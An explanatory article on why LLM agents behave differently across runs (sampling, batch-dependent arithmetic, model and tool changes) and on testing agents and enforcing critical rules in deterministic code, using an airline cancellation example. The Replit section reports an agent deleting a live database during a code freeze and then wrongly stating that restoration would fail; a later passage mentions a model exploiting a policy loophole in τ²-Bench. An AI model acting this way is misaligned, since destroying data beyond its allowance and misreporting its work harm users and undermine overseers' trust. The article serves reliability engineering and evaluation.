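# Measuring how a language model's behaviour varies, and keeping its critical actions in deterministic tools

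## Varying model output and fixed tool behaviour: the basic picture

A language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. It often gives different replies to the same request. In a chat window, usually little more than the wording differs. The variation matters more when a developer puts the model inside an *agent*, a program that lets the model call tools, such as a database search or a payment function, repeatedly until a task is complete. Two runs of an agent on the same request can end with the same message to the user but leave the database in different states.

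Teams that let agents act on real systems therefore run the agent many times on the same requests and count how often each behaviour occurs. They also put the *critical actions* (those whose errors are damaging or hard to reverse) in ordinary code that applies fixed rules. Such code is *deterministic*, meaning it gives the same result whenever the input and the recorded state are the same. To do either well, a team has to know where variation enters, which is first in the way a model produces text.

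### How a model picks its next token

A model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the highest-scoring tokens. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

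*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, works through a toy example. A customer-support agent handling a refund request has four possible next moves, each treated as a single token for simplicity. The table keeps the moves' scores fixed and varies only the temperature.

| Next move | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
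| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The decoder can take the most probable token every time, which is *greedy decoding*. More often it *samples*, drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and choosing the token whose range contains that number. At T = 1, a number below 0.637 means looking up the order, 0.637 to 0.839 means escalating, 0.839 to 0.981 means asking a question, and anything higher means a flat denial. The decoder therefore chooses something other than the most probable move in more than a third of requests, and it chooses the flat denial, which has by far the lowest score, in about one in fifty.

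Temperature changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, which equals exp((zᵢ − zⱼ) / T). Looking up the order scores 1.15 higher than escalation, which makes it about 3.2 times as likely at T = 1, about ten times at T = 0.5, and only 1.8 times at T = 2. Two related settings restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

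On some leading models, developers cannot lower the temperature to make an agent's behaviour vary less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove temperature and top_p from any request that has reasoning (the intermediate text a model generates before its answer) switched on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that switches reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, top_p and top_k, some values of which produce an error. Where a service does allow a temperature of zero, replies can still vary because of how providers run the models.

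Small differences also grow. The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so one unlikely draw early on can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens but return different sets of customers.

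### What a tool call is

A model only outputs tokens. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model may then generate a *tool call*, a structured request that contains a tool name and values for the arguments. The program around the model, known as the *harness*, picks out the call, runs the matching function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it produces an ordinary reply.

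OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's models, with execution "on the application side". Both companies also offer some tools, such as web search, that run on their own servers, but a tool that changes an airline's bookings will normally run in code written by the airline's developers. There is always ordinary software between the model's text and the booking database, and a developer can put a rule in it.

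### One cancellation request, step by step

The example throughout is an airline agent from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service conversations. The agent can book, change and cancel flights, and its instructions include a written policy. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into code that checks tool calls, quotes the cancellation rules. A customer may cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand over to a person. Before any action that updates the booking database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer.

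An invented customer booked an economy ticket four days ago. She has no insurance and has not flown yet, and the airline is operating the flight as planned. She asks to cancel because she booked by accident. None of the four grounds applies, so the agent should refuse. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a very similar test scenario, in which the customer later calls the accident a "change of plans". The following run goes wrong.

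| What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|
| The harness assembles the policy, the tool descriptions and the customer's message into one text | Deterministic |
| The model generates a call to the lookup tool with the booking number as its argument | Probabilistic |
| The harness runs the lookup and adds the booking record to the conversation | Deterministic |
| The model generates a message that lists the details and asks for a yes | Probabilistic |
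| The customer answers yes | Human, outside the system |
| The model generates a call to `cancel_reservation` with the booking number | Probabilistic |
| The harness runs the tool, which marks the booking as cancelled in the database | Deterministic |
| The model generates a message that confirms the cancellation | Probabilistic |

The lookup counts as deterministic even though it may return a different answer tomorrow. If the airline cancels the flight overnight, the recorded state changes, and the answer should change too.

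Once the booking record is in the conversation, the model could generate a refusal, a further question, a transfer to a person or a step towards cancelling, each with some probability. The policy text makes a refusal more likely but does not reduce the probability of the others to zero. No later check catches a mistaken cancellation, because the cancellation tool is *permissive*, meaning it executes any well-formed call. The benchmark's designers built it this way. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the policy document contains two warnings that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules.

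### Why a test with one expected output fails

A programmer who tests an ordinary function writes down an input and the one output it should give. Suppose the cancellation tool did check the rules. It should then return an error for a booking that the customer has partly flown. If it does so once, it will keep doing so until someone edits the code or changes the data.

The same test doesn't work on the whole agent, because there is no single right output. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different texts of just twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but a good refusal can still be worded in many ways. A developer can instead ignore the wording and check whether the booking is still in the database at the end.

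A pass still proves little. Suppose, for illustration, that the model proposes the forbidden cancellation in 8% of runs. A single test run then has a 92% chance of passing, and three independent runs have a 78% chance of all passing (0.92³), so most teams who tested this way would release the agent with the fault in it. A failure is also hard to interpret. If a test fails after a developer changes the instructions, the change may have broken something, or the model may have been failing in 8% of runs all along.

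So the team has to run the agent repeatedly and estimate rates, and a single overall average is not enough. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. If one always fails on multi-city trips and only on those, the airline can send them to its staff. It can't do this with an agent that fails on one request in ten at random, because it doesn't know in advance which requests will fail. Teams also can't count on better models to solve this problem, since Rabanser and colleagues found, across 15 models and two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

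### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose product builds software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live company database containing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's business, dates the incident to 18 July. The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which should have meant no changes to live systems.

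Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central fact. He publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this was "[u]nacceptable and should never be possible". The agent's account, which included a line about panicking, deserves much less weight because it is also generated text, and because the agent's output also wrongly stated that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin then restored it.

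One incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that the freeze did not stop the model from generating a destructive command or the software around it from executing that command. Masad announced fixes that included automatically separating the development database from the production one. If that separation works, a command issued during development cannot reach the live data, whatever the model generates.

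### Measuring proposals and enforcing rules

For a forbidden cancellation to happen, the model has to propose it and the code has to let it through:

P(forbidden cancellation) = P(model proposes it) × P(code executes it, given the proposal)

Repeated runs estimate the first factor, and the tool's code determines the second. At the invented rate of 8%, a permissive tool makes the second factor 1, and about 8 in every 100 customers like the one above get a cancellation to which they have no right. If the tool correctly checks the four grounds, the second factor is 0 and none of these customers gets a cancellation, although the model still proposes one just as often. Better instructions or a better model might reduce the 8% to 2% or 0.1%, which is worth having, but a limited number of runs can't prove that the rate is zero. Hydari and Iqbal recommend both measuring how the agent's behaviour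 is distributed in production and validating actions and their arguments before they run.

Even with good code, the model's behaviour needs measuring, because code can only act on what the model proposes. For example, a customer who booked yesterday evening is entitled to cancel this morning. If the model wrongly refuses, it makes no tool call, so no check runs and the customer is stuck with the ticket. Finding out how often this happens requires running the same request many times and counting the refusals. When the code blocks a proposal, the customer still needs an accurate explanation, which the model has to write.

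### A wrong rule is wrong every time

Deterministic code is only as good as the rule in it. An agent that errs in 8% of runs still gets the rest right, while a mistaken rule gives the wrong result for every customer it affects. There are several ways to make such a mistake with the cancellation policy. The policy lets a customer cancel if any ground holds, and *NOMOS* notes that a check must invert this permission and block the call when no ground holds. If a programmer instead blocks the call unless *all* the grounds hold, the code will consistently turn away almost everyone who qualifies.

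The confirmation rule in the *τ²-Bench* policy requires a yes before "any actions that update the booking database" and lists, in parentheses, booking, changing flights, editing baggage, changing cabin and updating passenger details. The list omits cancelling, which also updates the database, so a tool coded from the list will never require confirmation for a cancellation.

Sometimes the written policy doesn't cover a case that the code must handle. Customers cannot modify a basic economy ticket, but *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) observes that the policy doesn't specify whether an agent may cancel the ticket and book a new one, which has much the same effect. The code will either allow or block this on every run, so the airline's managers ought to decide which it should do before it is written.

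A correct rule can also receive a bad input. Code can look up in the records whether a booking is under 24 hours old, whether it is business class and whether the airline has cancelled the flight. But the insurance ground depends on why the customer wants to cancel, which the customer explains in conversation. If the model passes that reason to the tool as an argument, the check will treat the same stated reason the same way every time, but the model may state "accidental booking" in one run and "illness" in the next.

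## Why the same request gives different results

If a model gives the customer's reason as "accidental booking" in one run and "illness" in the next, it may have sampled different tokens. Sampling is the best-known source of variation, but agents also behave differently between runs when the developer has turned it off. The server's arithmetic can change with the number of other people using it, the provider can replace the model, a tool can return a different answer, and the customer can reply in different words. A developer can pay to remove some of these differences and has to measure the rest.

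### Sampling and seeds

A formula generates the decoder's pseudo-random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always produces the same series. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a model call is therefore random only until someone fixes the seed. With the seed, the model, the input text, the decoding settings and the numerical environment all fixed, the call returns the same output each time. A hundred different seeds can still give a hundred different replies, but a developer can reproduce any one of them by reusing its seed.

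The same text often gets different replies even at a temperature of zero, where decoding is greedy and needs no random numbers. This happens because the model's scores for possible next tokens change slightly between runs.

### How other users' traffic changes the arithmetic

Computers store a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1000 three times, the total is 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and 1000 plus 12 rounds to 1010.

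| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000; the same happens with the other two 4s | 1000 |
| In two halves | 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000; 4 + 4 = 8; 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010 | 1010 |

The exact answer is 1012. Real hardware keeps more digits in its running totals, so its errors are far smaller, but they arise in the same way.

A model's scores come from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its many cores. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to show why the order of the additions varies. A server handles requests that arrive at about the same time together, as a *batch*. If the batch holds one request, the program gives two of its numbers to each of two cores so that both have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work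 to give each core whole requests, and the core adds a, b, c and d in turn for each one. The table shows both orders. The order depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the differences to varying batch sizes. Many engineers had assumed instead that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and that the GPU adds up their results as they arrive. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that agree to the last bit, and the computation of a reply normally contains no addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. A server that received the same batch twice would return the same replies, but no single user can see or control the rest of the batch. Other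 users' requests affect a reply only through the size of the batch, so none of their text leaks into it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the differences.

A change in the last few digits of a score usually doesn't affect which token ranks first, but it can when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny numerical shift can reverse their order, and the model then continues the recipe from a different ingredient.

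To measure how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the operations that add up long lists of numbers with *batch-invariant* versions, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence that batch size caused the differences in this test, which covered only one prompt and one model.

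The number of tokens for which two replies match varies widely. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then ran them again while the server was handling about six requests a second. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs stopped matching almost at once. Numerical differences rarely change any given token, but an agent generates thousands of tokens in a run, and one changed token is enough to send it on a different course.

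### Changes in the model, the tools and the customer

The provider of a hosted model can change the system that runs under the model's name. Joshi and colleagues note that providers may introduce a new version without announcing it, and that OpenAI warned in its 2024 documentation of slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI offered a seed setting, and a code called `system_fingerprint` that helps developers notice such changes, but it promised only "mostly consistent" results.

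Unlike sampling, an update of this kind can change the rate the team is trying to estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the airline's agent proposes a forbidden cancellation in 8% of runs before an update and 3% after it. A team that unknowingly did half its runs before the update and half after would get an estimate of about 5.5%, which is wrong for both versions.

Tools also add variation. Hydari and Iqbal list live databases, web pages, files, clock time and users' replies among the things that can change what an agent observes, and note that no seed can hold a database row fixed or stop a service from timing out. In the cancellation example, a customer who booked 23 hours and 55 minutes ago can cancel for free, but the same request ten minutes later should be refused. If the lookup tool times out, the agent might try again, ask the customer for the booking details or hand over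 to a person. The harness can also assemble different text, for instance by retrieving other notes about the customer or offering another set of tools, so the model doesn't really get the same request.

The team can control most of this during a test, unlike the provider's servers. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots of the data and recorded or simulated tool responses. For the airline, that means restoring the same booking database and setting the same clock time before each run. The team also needs a working copy of the booking system, because the agent may make a call that it did not make in the recorded run, and there would be no recorded response for it.

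The last source of variation is the customer. In *τ²-Bench*, a second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. Its messages vary for the same reasons as the agent's, so two runs with the same starting instructions can be different conversations. It might mention the accidental booking straight away or only when the agent asks, and it might accept a refusal or argue with it. Real customers differ in these ways too, so a team would not want to remove all of this variation. A run may also fail because the simulated customer departed from its instructions or because the grader made a mistake.

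### Sixty thousand coding runs

The best measurement of how much all this matters for agents comes from programming. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a study from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, used the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Each task asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests judge the fix. The researchers tested three models:

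- Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model
- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding
- Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral

Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the value its developers recommend. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

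Most published results rest on one attempt per task. The ten attempts at each task gave each configuration ten such scores, and the best and worst differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. At its recommended temperature, for example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but a single run could have scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. A second run of the same unchanged agent could easily have looked like an improvement of three points.

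Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. In all six pairings of model and harness, scores varied at least as much as at the recommended temperature, measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, easily a quarter too high or too low, so the small increases that Bjarnason and colleagues found in some pairings may be chance.

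The study does not separate the effect of the server's arithmetic from other causes, such as small differences in what the tools returned. The researchers ran the two Qwen-based models on their own machines and used Devstral-2 through Mistral's hosted service, and results varied in both setups. The exact amount of variation may not carry over to newer models or to customer service. For instance, an agent that succeeds on nearly every task has less room to vary.

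The researchers also compared pairs of runs token by token. The median first difference came within the first 1% of the tokens in a run. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, it came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), a small delay relative to the length of a run.

Qwen3-32B attempted the same coding task twice at a temperature of zero, and only one attempt succeeded. The task was to change Django, a widely used framework for building websites, so that a programmer could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code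 in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and made a correct fix.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace the two runs' opposite outcomes to a difference at token 94. This is plausible, because the different wording led to different searches, which put different text in front of the model. But one pair of runs can't prove it, since the runs could have diverged again at many later points. Showing that the early wording mattered would require restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

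### Making output repeatable, and what it costs

A provider could remove the batch effect by processing each request alone, but that would waste most of the GPU's capacity. Engineers have developed several methods that waste less.

Batch-invariant operations use the same order of addition for every batch size, so the program can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up the work. The slowdown also affects every request in a batch, including those whose senders don't need repeatable output. Gond and colleagues measured this on SGLang, where eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the whole batch switched to the slower operations and the speed fell by 56%.

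Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens in the ordinary fast way and then checks them. At regular intervals it runs a fixed number of recent tokens through the model again, in a batch whose size never changes, so the second computation always adds numbers in the same order. If the two computations produce the same tokens, the system sends them to the user. If they differ, it discards everything after the last matching token, takes the next token from the second computation and continues from there. It checks only the requests that need repeatable output.

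Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed. Most fast operations then give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. Their system, CoRun, processes each new prompt on its own, then generates text in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy entries. It also gives each request its own series of random numbers, so seeded sampling is repeatable too.

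Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, note that a server varies more than batch size. It may also read a long prompt in pieces, or reuse saved work from an earlier request that began with the same text. Such reuse is common with agents, because each model call repeats the conversation so far. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another open-source serving program, on the small model Gemma3-4B, and found differences in all four setups. Even when only the batch changed, the raw scores matched exactly in only 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons, depending on the setup. Because this test counts even a one-bit difference as a mismatch, many of the mismatches may never have changed a token. Vosti, their own serving program, comes with a computer-checked proof that none of these variations affects the scores, although the proof assumes that some parts, such as the compiler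 and the GPU, work correctly. Its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons, across seven models.

The published costs come from different models and hardware, so the figures in the table are not a ranking.

| Method | Measured speed | Source and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant operations, early version | 42 seconds for 1,000 replies, against 26 normally | Thinking Machines Lab, Qwen3-8B on one GPU |
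| SGLang's repeatable mode | 24–36% fewer tokens per second than normal | Gond and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second than normal | Zhao and colleagues, three large models |
| LLM-42 | 911 tokens per second, against 931 normally | Gond and colleagues, one request in eleven repeatable |
| CoRun | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues, all requests repeatable |
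| Vosti | Generates text 1.36–3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's repeatable mode | Qin and colleagues, one GPU |

The right choice depends mostly on how many requests have to be repeatable. LLM-42 suits a service where few do. The two research teams disagree about its speed when every request must be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded about 18% of its tokens on an eight-billion-parameter model and 45% on a larger one that sends each token through only some of its parts. CoRun suits a large test session that keeps all 256 places in the batch busy. It was slower than batch-invariant operations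 when only one request was active and the batch had more than 64 places.

All of these methods have to run on the server. An airline can install one if it operates an open-weight model itself, but with a hosted model it depends on what the provider offers. The guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, the software version, the number format and the way the model is divided among GPUs, any of which can alter the arithmetic.

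### The dispute over removing randomness

Repeatable output is useful mainly for finding faults. When an agent wrongly cancels a booking, a developer wants to run the same conversation again, see the same wrong call, change something and find out whether the call goes away. If the reply can change by itself, the developer can't tell whether the change fixed the fault. Gond and colleagues add that some programming errors appear only with particular batches, and that safety audits need exact reproduction. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) extends the argument to outsiders, who cannot judge a very large model by reading its parameters but can check whether the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. After a disputed cancellation, for example, an investigator with the recorded conversation and the same setup could confirm that the model had generated the call.

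Reproducible computation also helps in training. Many models learn by generating attempts and receiving a reward for good ones, but the program that generates the attempts often computes slightly different probabilities from the program that trains the model on them. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Making the two programs agree exactly prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

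Joshi and colleagues disagree, and their slogan is "deterministic inference kills". They argue that a model computes a probability for every possible reply, and that fixing one reply per prompt hides what the model can do and how it can fail. A test that always takes the top token may never produce dangerous replies that have a low probability. They want developers to aim instead for stable frequencies, so that each kind of reply appears as often one day as the next, and for stable meaning, so that differently worded replies lead to the same outcome.

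Their main experiment used 17 models and four standard language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers rewrote the test questions, sometimes to confuse the model, without changing the right answers. They then compared a single greedy answer with a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Claude's accuracy on the rewritten questions was 79–82% of its accuracy on the originals with greedy decoding, and 85–91% with voting. Most of the other models also did better with voting. The paper also reports gains of 10 to 20 points from voting over 16 answers in a further experiment, but its graph of those results is still labelled "Placeholder", so they deserve little weight for now.

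The voting results support sampling more than once, but they are little evidence for or against batch-invariant arithmetic. The experiment compared one answer with ten, and a perfectly repeatable server can still give ten different answers if each uses a different seed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested CoRun's repeatability by sampling at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. The variation from batching is also not a useful substitute for sampling. At a temperature of zero it only reverses near ties, so it does not show how often the model would choose its less likely replies.

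The two sides partly agree. Joshi and colleagues accept that repeatable modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that a change has not broken something, but they object to making them the normal way to deploy and evaluate models. An airline can follow both pieces of advice. It can test the agent with many seeds at the settings it will use with customers, because testing at a temperature of zero would measure the wrong behaviour if the agent will run at a temperature of one. Where the server allows it, the airline can then replay individual failures exactly.

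### Repeatable on one wording

Exact repeatability also holds only when the input text is identical. A deterministic program need not return similar outputs for similar inputs. If a customer writes "I didn't mean to buy this" instead of "I booked by accident", the model receives different tokens and computes new scores, so the top token may change.

Suppose customers ask for the forbidden cancellation in 25 equally common wordings (the figures are invented). The airline's agent runs on a repeatable server at a temperature of zero. It always proposes the cancellation for two wordings and never for the other 23. The error rate across all customers is 8%, the same as for the agent that erred at random. But a team that picks one wording and runs it 1,000 times will see either no errors or 1,000, and it has a 92% chance of picking a wording that shows none. The last 999 runs add no information,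 whereas 25 runs, one per wording, would have found both faults.

In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, Claude's greedy answers lost about a fifth of their accuracy when the questions changed only in form. Some of those rewrites were deliberately confusing, so ordinary customers' wording might cause a smaller drop. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which small changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples substantially shifted models' scores. Repeatable answers, like rules in code, can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues observe that a server that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition of determinism.

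## Building a test suite and running it repeatedly

The 25 wordings of the cancellation request all test the same rule. To learn how the airline's agent handles the rest of its work, a team needs a *test suite*, a set of tasks run under a fixed procedure. Each *task* has a starting state, a request and a way to judge the result, and each complete attempt at a task is a *run*. The judging needs the most care, because more runs make an estimate more precise but don't correct errors in the answer key.

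### Writing the tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a small first suite of 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Developers can draw these tasks from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks they already make by hand. An airline that has not yet launched its agent can use requests that its human staff handled.

A task is ready when two people who know the policy would independently give the same run the same verdict. For example, the policy requires the agent to get confirmation before any update to the booking database, but its list of such updates omits cancelling. Two people might therefore disagree about a run in which the agent cancels an eligible booking without asking for confirmation, and the managers have to settle the rule before anyone can write the task. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution for each task, to show that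 the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 runs, the task is more likely to be at fault than the agent.

The suite also needs requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse. If every task were a forbidden cancellation, an agent that refused every request would get full marks. These five tasks, written for illustration, all concern cancellations.

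| Customer's situation | Right result |
|---|---|
| Economy ticket bought four days ago by accident, no insurance | Booking stays |
| Economy ticket bought yesterday evening | Booking cancelled |
| Economy ticket with insurance that covers illness, and the customer is ill | Booking cancelled |
| Business-class ticket, first flight already taken | Booking stays, and a person takes over |
| Unused business-class ticket, but the customer says no when the agent asks for confirmation | Booking stays |

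An agent that did nothing would leave the bookings correct in three of the five tests. Running a do-nothing program through the suite is worthwhile because it shows how much of the score an agent can get without acting.

### Resetting, running and recording

Every run should follow the same steps:

1. Restore the booking database from a saved copy and set the clock to the task's date and time.
2. Start a new conversation, with no notes left over from earlier runs.
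3. Let the agent work until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of turns, chosen in advance.
4. Save the final database and the full transcript.
5. Grade the saved files.

Without the reset, one run can affect the next. If the agent wrongly cancels the booking in the first run, the lookup tool will report a cancelled booking in the second, and the agent can't make the same mistake again. The team would then underestimate the error rate.

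The team should also record the exact model version, the settings, the instructions and tool descriptions, and the version of the harness, because changing any of these makes a different agent. It should record the versions of the simulated customer and the grader too, because a new version of either can change the score while the agent stays the same.

The transcript should contain every tool call, including failed ones, with its arguments, result and time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US government guidance on testing models, gives a practical reason. When the Princeton researchers had a language model check customer-service transcripts against a list of rules, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every agent, a pattern the overall success rates had not shown.

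### How τ-bench and τ²-bench judge a run

The airline policy in the running example comes from a family of benchmarks by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The first, τ-bench, appeared in 2024, and *τ²-Bench* extended it a year later. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read from the database and six that change it.

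After the conversation, the grader runs the calls in the answer key on a fresh copy of the starting database and compares the result with the database the agent left. For the customer who booked by accident, the key contains no changes, so the agent fails the run if it cancels anything. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as a total price.

*τ²-Bench* added three checks, and each task uses whichever suit it. Assertion functions test a single condition of the final state, such as whether a customer's phone service is connected. Written assertions describe something that should have happened in the conversation, such as the agent diagnosing the cause of a problem. Action matching checks whether the agent made each call in the reference solution.

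The benchmark's designers also wrote a program that builds telephone-support tasks from small parts. One function creates a fault, another fixes it and a third tests whether the fault is gone. The program confirms that a task counts as solved only after all the fixes have been made. An airline can test its own grader similarly by giving it a correct run and a deliberately wrong one for each task.

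The simulated customer is a weak point. Human annotators found that it made mistakes, such as departing from its instructions, in 47 of 100 airline conversations. In 13 of them the mistake was critical, meaning it made success impossible, so even a perfect agent would score only about 87% at that rate. Errors were less common in telephone support (16% of conversations, with critical errors in 6%), where the simulated customer operates a mock phone that limits what it can do. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, played the customer in these tests, and newer models may do better.

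A team that discards runs because of such mistakes has to check successful runs for them too. If it reviews only the failures, it will discard some failures and no successes, which inflates the score.

### Judging the state, the calls or the wording

Ordinary code can compare the final database with the expected one, and the agent can reach the right result by any route. But the comparison misses mistakes that don't change the database. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without the customer's confirmation leaves the same database as one that gets confirmation first. Similarly, an agent that correctly refuses to cancel but tells the customer to expect a refund leaves the same database as one that only refuses.

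It also goes wrong when several results are acceptable. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues audited τ-bench in *SABER* (2025) and found a task that allowed a new booking with either no bags or three free ones, but its answer key accepted only the booking without bags.

A grader can instead compare the agent's calls with a fixed list. This can catch a missing lookup or an extra payment, but it also fails good runs whose calls come in a different order. In another τ-bench task, the agent had to update a customer's flights, passenger details and baggage. The answer key gave one order, and Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with three that the policy allows. Checking only the order that the policy requires is usually better. For the airline, that means checking that the customer says yes after the agent lists the details and before the agent calls `cancel_reservation`.

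The wording of a reply is the hardest part to judge. Code can search for a refund amount, but a person or another language model has to decide whether an explanation is accurate. The airline should therefore use the database comparison to decide whether a booking task passes, use code to check the required order, and keep language-model judges for what code can't check.

Someone still has to read the failures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in *τ²-Bench* because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. An airline might view this less favourably than Anthropic does, but it would want to know about the loophole.

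### Loud and silent failures

Each failed run should also be labelled a *silent failure* if the final state is wrong but no tool reported an error, or a *loud failure* if at least one tool did. Code can assign the label by searching the tool results in the log for errors.

If the agent cancels the accidental booking and the permissive tool reports success, the failure is silent. Refusing a customer who booked yesterday evening is also a silent failure, because the agent never calls the tool. The failure is loud if the agent tries to cancel that customer's booking but gives up when the tool times out.

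The log should also record which call returned the error. A lookup might time out and succeed on the second attempt, and the model might then make a forbidden cancellation. This run counts as loud under the definition, even though the timeout had nothing to do with the cancellation.

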